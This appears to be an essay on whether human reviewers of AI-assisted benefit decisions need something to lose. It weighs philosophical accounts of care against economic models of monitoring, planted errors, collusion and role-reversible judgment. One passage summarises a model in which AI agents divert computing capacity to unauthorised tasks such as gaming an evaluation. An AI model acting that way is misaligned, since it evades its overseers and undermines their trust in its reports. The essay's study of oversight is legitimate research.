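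An overseer can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a clerk accidentally scans another woman's payslip into a claimant's file. The machine's recommendation fits the file, so a reviewer who only compares the two will approve it. A reviewer who wants to know whether this claimant is eligible has a reason to look at the name on the payslip. Smith wrote that judgment "defers", which Keer takes to mean that when a representation does not match the world, the judge goes by the world.

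Smith argued that a system capable of judgment must be able to tell right from wrong and "must care about the difference". He wanted this care to be even-handed, a "dispassionate passion" that gives the judge a reason to be accurate without favouring either verdict. In an abstract for a Santa Fe Institute talk, he described judgment as "accountable to the situation", which is different from being accountable to a manager.

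Smith also wrote that judgment belongs to a being "existentially committed to its own existence". A judge can meet that condition while risking nothing on the case in front of her, even though it sounds like a demand for something to lose.

It is less clear what Smith thought caring consists of. Keer could not tell how far Smith was describing a specific mechanism rather than sketching a general vision. Judgment is also a high standard for humans. According to Mitchell, Smith saw it as something human thinking should aspire to, so he did not assume that people always achieve it. An officer on her 180th file of the day may well be reckoning rather than judging, but she can still catch the errors that her routine covers.

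In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis (2019) proposes a similar limit on machines without relying on care or loss. He suggests that legal practice needs moral judgment, that moral judgment needs a first-person perspective, and that AI may be unable to have one.

### Jonas on life and concern

Jonas, a German-born philosopher and former student of Heidegger, thought that concern begins with the body. Haugeland's idea of care draws on Heidegger's, and Jonas complained that Heidegger never traced care back to physical needs such as food.

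In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas started from metabolism. A living thing has to keep replacing its matter or it dies, so food is good for it and poison is bad. Nothing is good or bad for a stone, which lasts by keeping the matter it has. In his review, *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, Di Paolo describes metabolism as already a "centre of concern". A thermostat, by contrast, is no worse off in a cold room. On this view, it and other goal-seeking machines have only derived purposes, because reaching their goals does nothing to keep them in existence.

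Of the three philosophers, only Jonas explains caring in terms of something a being can lose even if it has made no commitments. *Darwin's Jews*, from Manchester Jewish Studies, quotes him calling mortality "the price which the new possibility of being had to pay for itself".

Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct Jonas's case for purpose in nature in five steps. Scientists leave purposes out of their explanations as a matter of method, so they have not shown that none exist. Anyone who argues that purposes are unreal has a purpose, which is to convince other people. Humans evolved from other organisms, which makes it implausible that only humans have purposes. Metabolism helps to distinguish the things that have purposes. Finally, people, who are living bodies themselves, recognise purpose in other creatures by encountering them. Critics such as Mario Villalobos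 and Dave Ward object that Jonas projects human experience onto nature.

Even if every step succeeds, the conclusion is only that living things have purposes. It takes a further argument to show that nothing else could have them, and Di Paolo leaves open whether an artificial system without a metabolism might have purposes of its own.

The bigger difficulty for oversight is that Jonas's requirement excludes no human being. Every officer is alive and can die, including one who approves 200 recommendations a day without reading them. Jonas may have explained why living things can care about anything, but it does not follow that an officer can care about a particular decision only if they stand to lose something by it. The helicopter mechanic risks his life on his own work, but very few overseers do.

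Di Paolo also asks whether the values of more complex animals, such as care for their offspring, can go beyond the value of staying alive, and he finds no answer in Jonas's book. If these values can, a person could keep caring about something after her own survival no longer depends on anything she does.

### An examiner with nothing to lose

Suppose an agency sends a batch of old refusals to an outside examiner. She is so rich that no fee or fine matters to her. She signs her report with a number that nobody can trace to her. Her doctors expect her to die within days, and the agency will open the report only after her death. She reads every file carefully anyway. She notices the back pay, works out that the claimant was eligible, and writes down why the refusal was wrong.

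If the agency acts on the examiner's report, she is a real check, because the refusal would have stood without her. She would have lost no money or reputation by working carelessly, and nobody could have asked her to explain it. The inspector on her last day before retirement at least had her reputation to protect. The examiner cannot even expect to regret a mistake, since she will not live to hear about it. She might feel ashamed while skipping a file, but only because she cares about getting it right.

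Few people may be like her, but a single clear case counts against the conceptual version of the stake condition. Her case also fits what Jonas said about living things. She is alive and can care, and she will die soon however well she checks.

A checker who cares about the answer only out of conscience is still a real check, so if conscience does not count as a stake, a stake is not necessary. A defender of the condition can count her caring as a stake, but then the condition adds nothing to a requirement that checkers care.

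Going back to the weaker reading of the purpose condition, which only requires a checker to try, does not help. The contractor whose pay depends on an audit tries without caring about the answer, but he has money to lose. If caring also counts as a stake, the stake condition amounts to little more than the claim that people who try have some reason for trying.

### Whether caring is itself a stake

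A defender could accept that caring is a stake and argue that it is a special kind of stake. The examiner wants the claimants to get what the agency owes them. If she misses an error, she does not get what she wants, and some philosophers would say that her life has gone worse even if she never finds out. Haugeland's account offers some support, since a person who sees herself as a careful examiner could lose that view of herself.

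Caring about something exposes a person to loss. But the examiner would lose something by checking badly only because she already cares, so this loss cannot explain why she cares, and an agency cannot use it to make an indifferent officer more careful. The claim that overseers need something to lose was interesting because it seemed to give agencies a reason to change their overseers' circumstances, but on this reading it no longer does.

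The philosopher Bennett Helm gives defenders further support. In *Giving a Damn*, a 2017 collection of essays on Haugeland, he argues that people must be "answerable to each other" to have a shared, objective truth. A private commitment to the truth is not enough, he argues, because someone could make up new rules for chess, commit to them sincerely, and dismiss all criticism on the grounds that he is playing a different game. An officer could similarly decide that "eligible" means "deserving" and conscientiously check every file against her own standard.

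If Helm is right, answerability is part of checking properly, as well as a way to keep people working hard. That would make one form of stake part of the purpose condition. But an officer can accept public standards and take criticism seriously even when nobody is in a position to question her. The dying examiner, for example, applies the agency's rules and writes down her reasons so that other people can find fault with them, even though she will be dead by then and their criticism can't embarrass her.

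### What an agency can verify

Another reply drops the claim that each checker needs a stake. It argues that managers can see which officers face audits and penalties but not which ones care, since an officer who only says she cares may do just as well at a job interview as one who does. On this view, an agency should give every officer something to lose because it cannot tell which of them would work carefully without it.

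Suppose an agency has 100 officers with equal workloads. Seventy of them care about the answer and catch 80% of errors, while the other 30 are indifferent and catch 20%, so the agency catches 62% overall. If it introduces penalties that raise the indifferent officers' rate to 60% and leave the others unaffected, the overall rate rises to 74%, so the penalties are worth having even though 70 of the officers didn't need them.

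But penalties may also lead the officers who care to spend time on paperwork that protects them from blame. If their rate falls from 80% to below about 63%, the agency catches fewer errors than before. So this reply supports the helpfulness version of the stake condition, and perhaps the reliability version for a large staff, as long as the penalties do not harm the work of already careful officers too much. Anyone who gives this reply concedes that the examiner did not need a stake.

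The difference in what managers can see is also smaller than it looks. They know they have announced a £100 fine, but they cannot see whether an officer expects to pay it or would mind paying it, and the rich examiner would not mind. They can see which officers query odd payslips when nothing requires them to. This is imperfect evidence of caring, since an officer who knows that managers are watching may query payslips only to appear to care.

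An agency can also plant errors in the queue, including some that its instructions do not cover, and see which officers catch them, whatever the officers' motives. But somebody has to think of an error before planting it. To catch errors nobody has thought of, the agency depends on officers who have some other reason to look. A penalty gives them that reason only if they expect to be caught when they don't look.

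## The incentive argument: why an unexposed checker may not look

Checking a file takes effort, and a selfish officer has no reason to bother if nobody will ever ask about the result. Economists call this kind of carelessness at other people's expense moral hazard, and the most familiar argument for the stake condition applies the idea to oversight.

1. Checking a case properly costs the checker effort.
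2. If she misses an error, the harm falls on other people.
3. So a checker who is unexposed, meaning that she loses nothing by checking badly, will check too little.
4. So a real check needs an exposed checker.

Step 3 follows only if the checker considers just what she herself stands to gain or lose, and the dying examiner did not. Step 4 is stronger than step 3 justifies. A reviewer who opens one file in ten and catches every error in it stops a tenth of the errors, so she is a real check by the removal test, though a poor one. The argument therefore fits the reliability version of the condition better than the conceptual version. It can also be used to estimate how much a checker would need to have at stake before she looked.

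### When it pays to look

Take a reviewer at a welfare agency in Dublin who approves or overrides an AI system's recommendations. Let *c* be what a proper check costs her in effort, and let *p* now be the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let *q* be the probability that somebody traces a missed error to her, and *L* what she loses if they do. In this simple version, she always finds the error if she looks. If she approves a file unread, she loses *p* × *q* × *L* on average. So looking pays only when

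*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*.

Suppose a checker values the effort of each check at €5, the system is wrong in one case in 500, and auditors trace one missed error in five. She will then be penalised for one in every 2,500 files she leaves unread, so she will look only if the penalty is above €12,500. That is a large penalty for one mistake, though losing her job could cost her as much.

Whether she should look is a separate question, which depends on how much harm a check prevents. If a wrong decision does €30,000 of harm to a claimant, a check prevents €60 of harm on average and is well worth €5. But if her penalty is €5,000, skipping the file saves her €5 and costs her only €2 on average, so she skips it. If a wrong decision did only €1,000 of harm, the check would cost more than the €2 of harm it prevented on average, and leaving the file unread would not be a failure of oversight.

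The reviewer acts on her belief about *p*, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' misjudgments of an AI system's ability affect their effort. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model acted as the reviewer and checked drafts for wrong company figures. 30% of the drafts contained an error, but when the researchers told the model that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures.

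### Why better systems need larger penalties

Suppose engineers improve the Dublin system until it is wrong only once in 5,000 cases. A check still costs the reviewer €5 and prevents €6 of harm on average, so it is just worth making. But she will look only if the penalty exceeds €125,000, which is more than three years' pay for someone who earns €40,000. Even if the agency traced every missed error, the penalty would have to exceed €25,000.

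Bonuses are even less practical. Suppose the agency verifies every decision and pays a bonus for each correct one. To make a €5 check worthwhile, the bonus would need to be €2,500 per case with the old system and €25,000 per case with the new one. The agency would pay nearly all of these bonuses for decisions the machine got right by itself.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, managers may respond by delaying the technology, by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans had similarly concluded in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an organisation that wants effort from its staff has a reason to invest less in the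 reliability of its AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a better AI system did put less effort into each résumé, as Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses to any payment rule that depends only on whether workers' answers turn out to be correct, including random spot checks, rewards for overall accuracy and comparisons between workers. They assumed that pay cannot fall below zero, so a worker can miss out on a bonus but cannot owe a fine. Under all these rules, the payment needed to maintain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

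How fast the payment must grow depends on the payment rule. Under linear rules, such as a fixed sum per correct answer, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. For the wider class of rules, Yin and colleagues proved a minimum that grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, if workers are indifferent to risk. When errors fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, the minimum for linear rules rises tenfold and the minimum for the wider class by about 37%. A nonlinear rule might therefore cost much less than a flat bonus, but the proof does not show that any rule achieves the lower minimum.

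The agency would also save money if it knew where the system was likely to fail. Suppose all the improved system's errors occur in one recognisable tenth of the cases, such as claims that involve back pay. Within that tenth, the system is wrong once in 500 cases, so a penalty of €12,500 is again enough to make the reviewer read those files. This is why Bastani and Cachon prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything.

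### Planted errors

An agency can also plant cases with errors in the reviewer's queue, which gives her more errors to find without making the system worse for claimants. Yin and colleagues call these "sentinel" tasks. If the Dublin agency plants an error in one case in 50 and always traces a miss, a loss of about €250 is enough, because 1/50 × €250 = €5. Further improvements to the system hardly change that figure.

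The same scheme works with a bonus. If the agency pays the reviewer €250 for every planted error she catches, it spends an average of €5 per case, which equals the cost of her effort in checking. The flat bonus for correct decisions would have cost €25,000 per case.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on a survey about American presidential candidates' messages and on protein data. It reached the same statistical precision as the methods they compared it with for roughly 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. But they modeled workers' effort with formulas, so these savings depend on real workers responding to bonuses as the formulas assume.

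A reviewer could also cheat by overriding every recommendation without reading any. She would catch all the planted errors but also reverse the correct recommendations. To prevent this, the agency has to include cases it knows the machine got right, and penalise her for overriding those too.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* cites an earlier finding that airport screeners recognised some of the fictional threats as artificial. In interviews, screeners also described weapons in places where no terrorist would put them because they would be too easy to find. A screener who can spot the fakes at a glance could score well while paying little attention to everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have already corrected. For a welfare agency, these might be old refusals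 that a tribunal overturned.

A €250 penalty is enough only if the agency records every miss. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office reported that individual airports had not been sending all their results from tests with planted threats to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. If the Dublin agency lost half its records, it would have to double the penalty to €500.

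A reviewer with a good reason to look may still miss errors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when only 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that nothing was there. One planted error in 50 cases is also 2%, so a rate high enough to make looking worthwhile may be too low to keep reviewers good at finding errors.

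*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that American airport screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial classes. Covert tests suggest there is much room for improvement. ABC News reported that undercover testers got past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, a screener did look, patting down a tester who had set off an alarm, but missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

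### Who monitors the monitor?

Somebody has to plant the errors, keep the records and pay out honestly, and that person may cut corners too. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz took up this problem in a 1972 article on why firms exist. When people work as a team, it is hard to tell from the result who did what, so each member can slack at the others' expense. A monitor can watch them, but she can slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever remains of the team's earnings after everyone else has been paid, so that any slacking she fails to prevent costs her money.

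This describes the owner of a small workshop quite well, but it would be a bad way to run a benefits office. A contractor that kept any unspent part of the benefits budget would have a stake in the verdict, because it would profit from every refusal, right or wrong.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, objects that the arrangement can fail even in a firm. If only the monitor can see who worked, and the workers' wages come out of her share, she gains by reporting that they slacked. He proposes instead a contract that "makes the monitor responsible for monitoring".

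In the 2010 working version of his paper, Rahman gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he'll report one without counting. If she pays him for reporting that everything matches, he'll report that. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

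So Ann sometimes secretly takes money out of the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting, so the scheme gives him a stake in being accurate. Unlike a scheme that only rewards people for catching planted errors, this one gives him nothing extra for raising a false alarm.

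Rahman calculates the payments with another pair, a monitor called Robinson and a worker called Friday. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to slack, and pays Robinson only for reporting correctly which he did. Suppose the effort of monitoring is equivalent to losing one unit of pay, and the owner tells Friday to slack one day in ten. Robinson earns about 1.1 units for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting slacking. If he gives the same answer every day without monitoring, he earns one unit a day on average, whichever answer he picks. If he monitors, he earns two on average, which is worth one after subtracting his effort. He is equally well off either way, so raising both payments slightly makes monitoring the better choice.

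As with the Dublin reviewer, rarer tests need larger stakes. If the owner tells Friday to slack only one day in 1,000, Robinson's payment for noticing has to rise to 1,000 units. With frequent tests the owner loses some of Friday's work, but Rahman points out that a test need not involve slacking, since the owner could ask Friday to change the colour of his socks instead.

Rahman assumes the owner can commit to the contract. If Ann could take the money and then deny it, Bob would have no reason to trust the deal. The contract also depends on secrecy, because Friday and Robinson can both rest if Friday tells Robinson what the owner said. Rahman concedes the contract cannot prevent Robinson from buying that information. At the Dublin agency, the colleague who plants the errors could tip off a friend.

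### Collusion along a chain

An agency might hire a second monitor to watch the first, and a third to watch the second. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested closing the chain into a circle, so that the first monitor checks the last. But the monitors can also agree to protect each other. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, worked out what would keep the monitors in a chain honest if each can bribe the next and none has any ethical motive.

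Suppose an auditor invents an accusation, and an inspector finds out. The auditor will pay the inspector to keep quiet, up to the amount of the fine he faces. So the inspector's reward for exposing him must be at least as large as that fine. But a large reward tempts the inspector to accuse the auditor without investigating. To deter her, the fine for a false accusation must be larger than her reward, because the next monitor will not always catch her. The next monitor then needs a still larger reward to turn down the inspector's bribe.

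If false accusers get away with it one time in five, each fine has to be at least 25% higher than the reward for accusing in order to deter them. If the first reward is €1,000, the sums pass €1 million after 31 steps. Strulovici proved that when investigations sometimes fail to find real wrongdoing and rewards have any upper limit, nobody in such a chain investigates truthfully. Real chains are much shorter than 31 steps, which doesn't solve the problem because the last monitor has nobody above her who could punish her.

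Evidence, like money, can run out. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) uses a doping test with two blood samples as its main example. The laboratory that tests the second sample uses up the last of the evidence, so nobody can ever contradict it. If it doesn't care about the truth, it can report whatever suits it or skip the test. The first laboratory knows that the second's report won't depend on the blood, so it has no reason to be truthful either. The same reasoning applies with 1,000 samples, working backwards from the last.

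A mathematical proof is different, because anyone can check it again. Strulovici shows that even unethical checkers can then be kept truthful with suitable rewards for those whose findings later checks confirm and punishments for those whose findings they contradict. A benefits file is somewhere in between, because another auditor can reread a payslip years later but can't repeat a phone call to an employer who has since died. An agency that wants its penalties to work should therefore keep the documents.

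Strulovici calls a person "ethical" if their preferences depend directly on the fact in question, which is roughly what caring about the answer meant for the officer who rang the employer. So when evidence runs out, penalties alone are not enough, and somebody has to care about the answer, though not everybody. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the second laboratory is honest, the first risks exposure whenever it lies, and a large enough penalty can keep it truthful. One checker with a purpose and nothing to lose may therefore make the other checkers' stakes effective.

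### Hammurabi's builder

Taleb and Sandis argue that anyone involved in an action that might harm others should be exposed to some damage themselves, whatever the context. They would not rely on inspectors to be honest without this exposure. They call the rule "certainly necessary", though perhaps not sufficient.

Their model is the code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian king, which some 3,800 years ago set the death penalty for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. They do not want modern builders executed, and accept that a financial penalty can replace execution. The builder always knows more about the risks than the client does, and can save money by cutting corners where nobody will look, with the foundations being the best place. He can also fool an inspector, because he knows more about the risks than the inspector does.

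This supports exposing the people who create a risk, but it gives less support for exposing the people who check it. If an inspector can't see the foundations, threatening him with death won't help him see them. He will refuse to approve any house, or find another job. In the Dublin agency, the company that built the AI system resembles the builder, and the reviewer resembles the inspector. The EU's AI Act sets fines for organisations but none for individual reviewers, so it is closer to Hammurabi's rule than to the stake condition.

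Taleb and Sandis also give a reason for exposure that does not depend on anyone responding to incentives. Exposure removes people who sincerely try but are bad at the job, and who would not improve if offered a bonus. Bad drivers, for example, share the danger they create, so sooner or later they crash and stop endangering others. Likewise, a forecaster who bets his own money on bad forecasts eventually goes bankrupt.

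Without exposure, people can do well by hiding rare disasters. Taleb and Sandis show this with a manager who receives a share γ of every gain, pays nothing towards losses, and keeps the job until the first bad year. Let *F*⁺ be the probability that a year is good, and *E*⁺ the average gain in a good year. The probability of exactly *k* good years followed by a bad one is (*F*⁺)ᵏ × (1 − *F*⁺), which gives an average of *F*⁺/(1 − *F*⁺) good years. Over a long enough period, the manager's expected pay is therefore about

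γ *E*⁺ *F*⁺/(1 − *F*⁺).

Suppose the manager takes 20% of the gains and can choose between two funds, each of which makes €10 million in a good year. The cautious fund has a good year 80% of the time and otherwise loses €10 million, so investors gain an average of €6 million a year before fees. The manager can expect four good years before the first loss, and €8 million in pay. The reckless fund has a good year 99% of the time and otherwise loses €2 billion, so investors lose an average of about €10 million a year before fees. The manager can expect 99 good years before the first loss, and €198 million in pay. Even if the manager retires after 30 years, the expected pay from the reckless fund is about €52 million.

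The formula does not include the size of the loss. The manager would earn the same if the bad year cost investors €2 trillion, and so gains by making losses rare but not by making them small. A reviewer who keeps her job until the first scandal is in a similar position. It is in her interest to correct the small errors that claimants complain about, but not to spend a week looking for a rare flaw that might one day cause thousands of people to be refused at once.

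This is a good argument against that kind of pay, but it does not show that exposure is always necessary, because it assumes a manager who cares only about pay. Taleb and Sandis also object on moral grounds to people who keep the benefits of a risk and pass on its costs. That objection would apply even to a manager who happened to choose the cautious fund.

### Rare failures and unpayable losses

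A filter works only if failures are frequent enough to identify bad checkers and mild enough to leave time to replace them. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 files a day without opening any of them. If the system is wrong in one case in 500, and one missed error in five is traced back to her, the agency will catch her after about 2,500 files, or 12 to 13 working days. If the system were wrong once in a million cases, catching her would take about 5 million files, or 100 years.

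The filter can also remove the wrong people. A careful reviewer who catches nine errors in ten would have her first traced miss after about 125 days at the original error rate. An agency that dismissed people for a single mistake would lose her within months, so it has to compare how often reviewers miss errors. When errors are very rare, it will have too few to make that comparison.

Planted errors partly answer this argument, since they let an agency find careless reviewers without waiting for real harm. A nuclear plant can likewise test its operators in a simulator. But these tests only cover disasters that somebody has thought to simulate, and Taleb and Sandis worry most about the ones nobody predicted.

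Penalties are also limited by what people can pay, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe. If the manager of the reckless fund had to bear 20% of its losses, the fund would no longer be attractive, but she could not pay €400 million. Suppose the most the Dublin reviewer can lose is a year's salary of €40,000. If a check costs her €5 and a missed error has a one-in-five chance of being traced to her, no possible penalty will make her look once errors are rarer than 1 in 1,600. More expensive checks require larger penalties. For a €1,000 safety test that finds a fatal flaw once in a million times, the penalty would have to be €1 billion, even if the failure were always traced to her.

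Here, too, the agency can replace a single enormous loss with frequent small ones. The €250 penalty for missing a planted error is affordable however much harm a real error would do. According to Rahman's analysis of limited payments, when a monitor can lose only so much, tests have to detect carelessness more often to compensate. Taleb and Sandis accept that exposure has limits. If an organisation can't arrange such tests either, they recommend changing the system so that errors do less harm. They add that when a risk threatens a whole system, certain people should never take some decisions at all.

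### When everyone would suffer

Even when a disaster could kill everyone, an overseer who meets the stake condition may have little incentive to check carefully. The disaster would kill her too, but her own carelessness may make very little difference to whether it happens.

Suppose one reviewer among many thousands can reduce the risk of such a disaster by one in a billion if she checks a case properly, and she values her own life at €10 million. The check is worth one cent to her. It is worth €80 million to the world's eight billion people if they each value their lives as much as she values hers. If she is selfish, she will not make a check that takes effort she values at €5, even though she is fully exposed to the result.

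Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a formal version of the problem, with investors in place of reviewers. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a common loss is to destroy part of the economy's output. Investors in AI account for this danger when they value the capacity, but each treats the probability of the loss as fixed because no single firm is big enough to change it. Under certain conditions, they invest more in AI than is good for everyone.

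In Pinter's model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can lower the risk without reducing useful production. Extra verification alone may not help. When every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. The AI agents then have more reason to divert capacity, which offsets part of the benefit. The model is theoretical, and Pinter got his central estimates by asking AI models for plausible values. Those estimates imply that common risk adds little to diversion for now.

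Shared fate gives people a stronger reason to take care when few others are checking for the same errors. An engineer who runs the last safety test before a release might believe that skipping it would raise her own risk of death by one in 100,000. If she values her life at €10 million, the test is worth €100 to her, so she will run it if it takes €5 of effort. If she expects a colleague to run a separate test that catches nine errors in ten, her own test matters only for the errors the colleague misses, and its value to her falls to €10. With two such colleagues, it falls to €1, which is less than the €5 of effort, so she would skip the test even though her life is at stake.

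## The moral argument: those who judge should be open to judgment

If a benefits officer already catches every error, the incentive argument gives her agency no reason to expose her to loss. Under the legitimacy version of the stake condition, a claimant might still object to her, for instance if the officer belonged to a group that no benefit rule could ever affect.

### Judgment as self-rule

Two American law professors, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, turned this complaint into a theory. The usual reason for keeping humans involved in decisions is that they catch errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expected that reason to wear thin as machines improved, so they looked for one that would hold even if machines judged better than people. They called it role-reversibility, the requirement that whoever judges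 could also have been the one judged. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a democracy citizens rule themselves, and judging one another is part of ruling.
2. A judgment is an act of self-rule only if the judge and the person judged could have swapped places.
3. Someone whom a rule cannot reach could never have been judged under it.
4. So someone whom a rule cannot reach does not exercise democratic judgment when applying it to others.

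The judge and the defendant must each be able to imagine trading places with the other. According to a passage that Frank Pasquale quotes in his 2019 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the judge should be able to say that we chose to bind ourselves in this way, and that someone else happens to be the one who must answer today. The defendant should be able to say that we run this process ourselves, and that someone else happens to be running it today.

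Jurors pass the test in both directions, since a juror could have been on trial and most defendants could have sat on a jury. This is why the criminal jury is the main example in the 2019 article. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson count this among the best reasons to keep juries, though they do not think people invented juries for this reason. A professional judge passes less fully, because the police can arrest her like anyone else, but few defendants have the law degree they would need to do her job.

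The first premise limits the argument's scope. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgment only in "certain spheres". Their argument doesn't extend to a mechanic who passes a helicopter as safe, since the mechanic is not ruling anybody. It covers the benefits officer because she applies the law to fellow citizens, although much less is at stake than in a criminal trial.

The second premise is the easiest to deny. A parliament could vote to let a machine decide benefit claims, and voters could throw out the members who supported it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) quotes the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who wrote that a democratic state needs a system of collective control "in which individuals equally share". Citizens might share control of a machine equally by voting on it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would reply that people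 who receive judgments from outside are like people waiting on an oracle, and that voting for the oracle does not put any of them in its position. The second premise is then a claim about which kind of self-rule is worth having, and a person who thinks voting is enough can reasonably reject it.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson concede that role-reversibility may not improve accuracy, but say that it would still have "intrinsic value". They also say that decision-makers need it to take the process seriously, which sounds like a claim about how people behave. The moral argument is safer without that claim, which could be false, since a judge with no fear of prison may still agonise over every sentence.

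They end by telling science-fiction enthusiasts that the legal system will be ready for robot judges "when it incorporates robo-defendants". Naming a robot as a defendant would not be enough. Pasquale points out that a robot cannot experience punishment as a human does, and he cites a warning by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields". A company could let a court confine its robot for ten years and lose very little. For the roles of judge and defendant to be truly reversible, the sentence would have to be bad for the robot in something like the way that prison is bad for a person.

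### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argued in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that reversibility is also desirable in judges because it "facilitates mercy". A judge who thinks "there but for the grace of God go I" has a reason beyond any rule to spare a defendant. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and "impossible, even in principle, to automate".

Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguished justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is undeserved by definition and which legal rules cannot fully explain. The law school's summary describes mercy only as "far harder to automate", a softer claim that is easier to defend.

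A program could spare one defendant in 100 at random. Those defendants would get leniency they did not deserve, but few people would call it mercy, because the program spared them for no reason. Mercy seems to require something like compassion. But a judge can feel compassion for a defendant even if the judge could never face the same sentence.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez draw partly on Seneca, who wrote a treatise on mercy for his pupil, the Roman emperor Nero. Nero was almost entirely above the law, so Seneca must have thought that a ruler in that position could be merciful. Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023) explains that the treatise opens by arguing that Nero would gain from regularly showing mercy, because his subjects would honour and obey him instead of hating him and plotting against him. Seneca was offering Nero a stake in the verdict, since leniency would make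 him popular whether or not it was wise in a particular case.

One merciful emperor does not refute the claim that reversibility makes mercy easier. A defender of the claim can also say that Nero shared his subjects' human weaknesses, though not their legal position. But if their common humanity explains his mercy, a judge can be merciful without being subject to the rule.

*Critical Mercy in Criminal Law* (2023) takes a different idea from Seneca. It distinguishes "beneficent" mercy, which spares people harsh treatment that they deserve, from "critical" mercy, which treats people justly when unjust rules call for something harsher. For example, a rule might refuse benefits to anyone who applies late, including a woman who was in hospital on the day of the deadline. An officer with the authority to pay her anyway needs to see that the rule is unjust in her case, but does not need to be someone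 who could ever miss a deadline.

Mercy can also conflict with checking the machine's work. If the machine correctly recommends refusing a claim under a fair rule, and the officer pays it out of pity, her decision is a new error under the removal test. When she shows critical mercy, she corrects a fault in the rule, which the machine may have applied perfectly. Either kind of mercy could be a good reason to give officers discretion, but neither gives an agency reason to expect them to catch more of the machine's mistakes.

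### Other ways to the same ends

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply, *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), accepts that democracy requires reversibility when the judges are human. But it describes reversibility as a formal ideal that serves "substantive ends", and argues that a society with AI judges might achieve those ends without it.

Whether he is right depends on the ends. One end may be to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear. A machine has no taxes to avoid and no relatives to favour, although the company that sells it may have interests. Another end may be to give people a fair chance to challenge a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that they get reasons, short published deadlines and a second look that is "more than theatrical". Providers could not choose which appeals to allow, reviewers would have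 guaranteed access to the record, and successful appeals would visibly lead to remedies and policy changes. A benefits agency could offer all of this even if its reviewers will never claim a benefit themselves.

Equal standing is harder to replace. If reversibility is valuable because it means that nobody stands permanently above anyone else, a system without it lacks that equality, however well its appeals work. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value reversibility for itself as well as for the ends it serves, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who treats it as a means, cannot refute them just by showing that machines serve those ends.

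In Isaac Asimov's fiction, a computer called Multivac works out whom the people would elect, so they no longer need to vote. Even if it always named the right winner, many citizens would feel they had lost something. If they are right, a procedure can matter apart from its results. That would support Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, but it would not show that swapping places with a judge matters in this way.

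The dispute makes little difference for human overseers, because both sides think human judges should be reversible. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also opposes AI judges, but for a different reason. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* argues that an AI system might predict a good judge's decision from patterns in legal texts without basing it on the kind of reasons a valid decision needs. That objection would apply even to a robot that could go to prison.

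Both sides also assume that the human really judges. If the benefits officer approves recommendations without reading them, the machine decides the claims, and it makes no difference that she could one day be a claimant. Pasquale cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that whoever hears a case must decide it. He adds that it is not enough for people to gather data for more authoritative machines. An agency that wants legitimacy from an officer who could trade places with claimants therefore has to give her the time and power to reach her own decision.

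### Vulnerability and responsibility

A related argument concerns who must answer for harm after it happens. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when an automated system does damage and nobody seems to be responsible. They usually trace the gap to a lack of knowledge or control. *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* explains that the knowledge condition concerns what a person knew or should have known, and the control condition concerns their power to influence the outcome.

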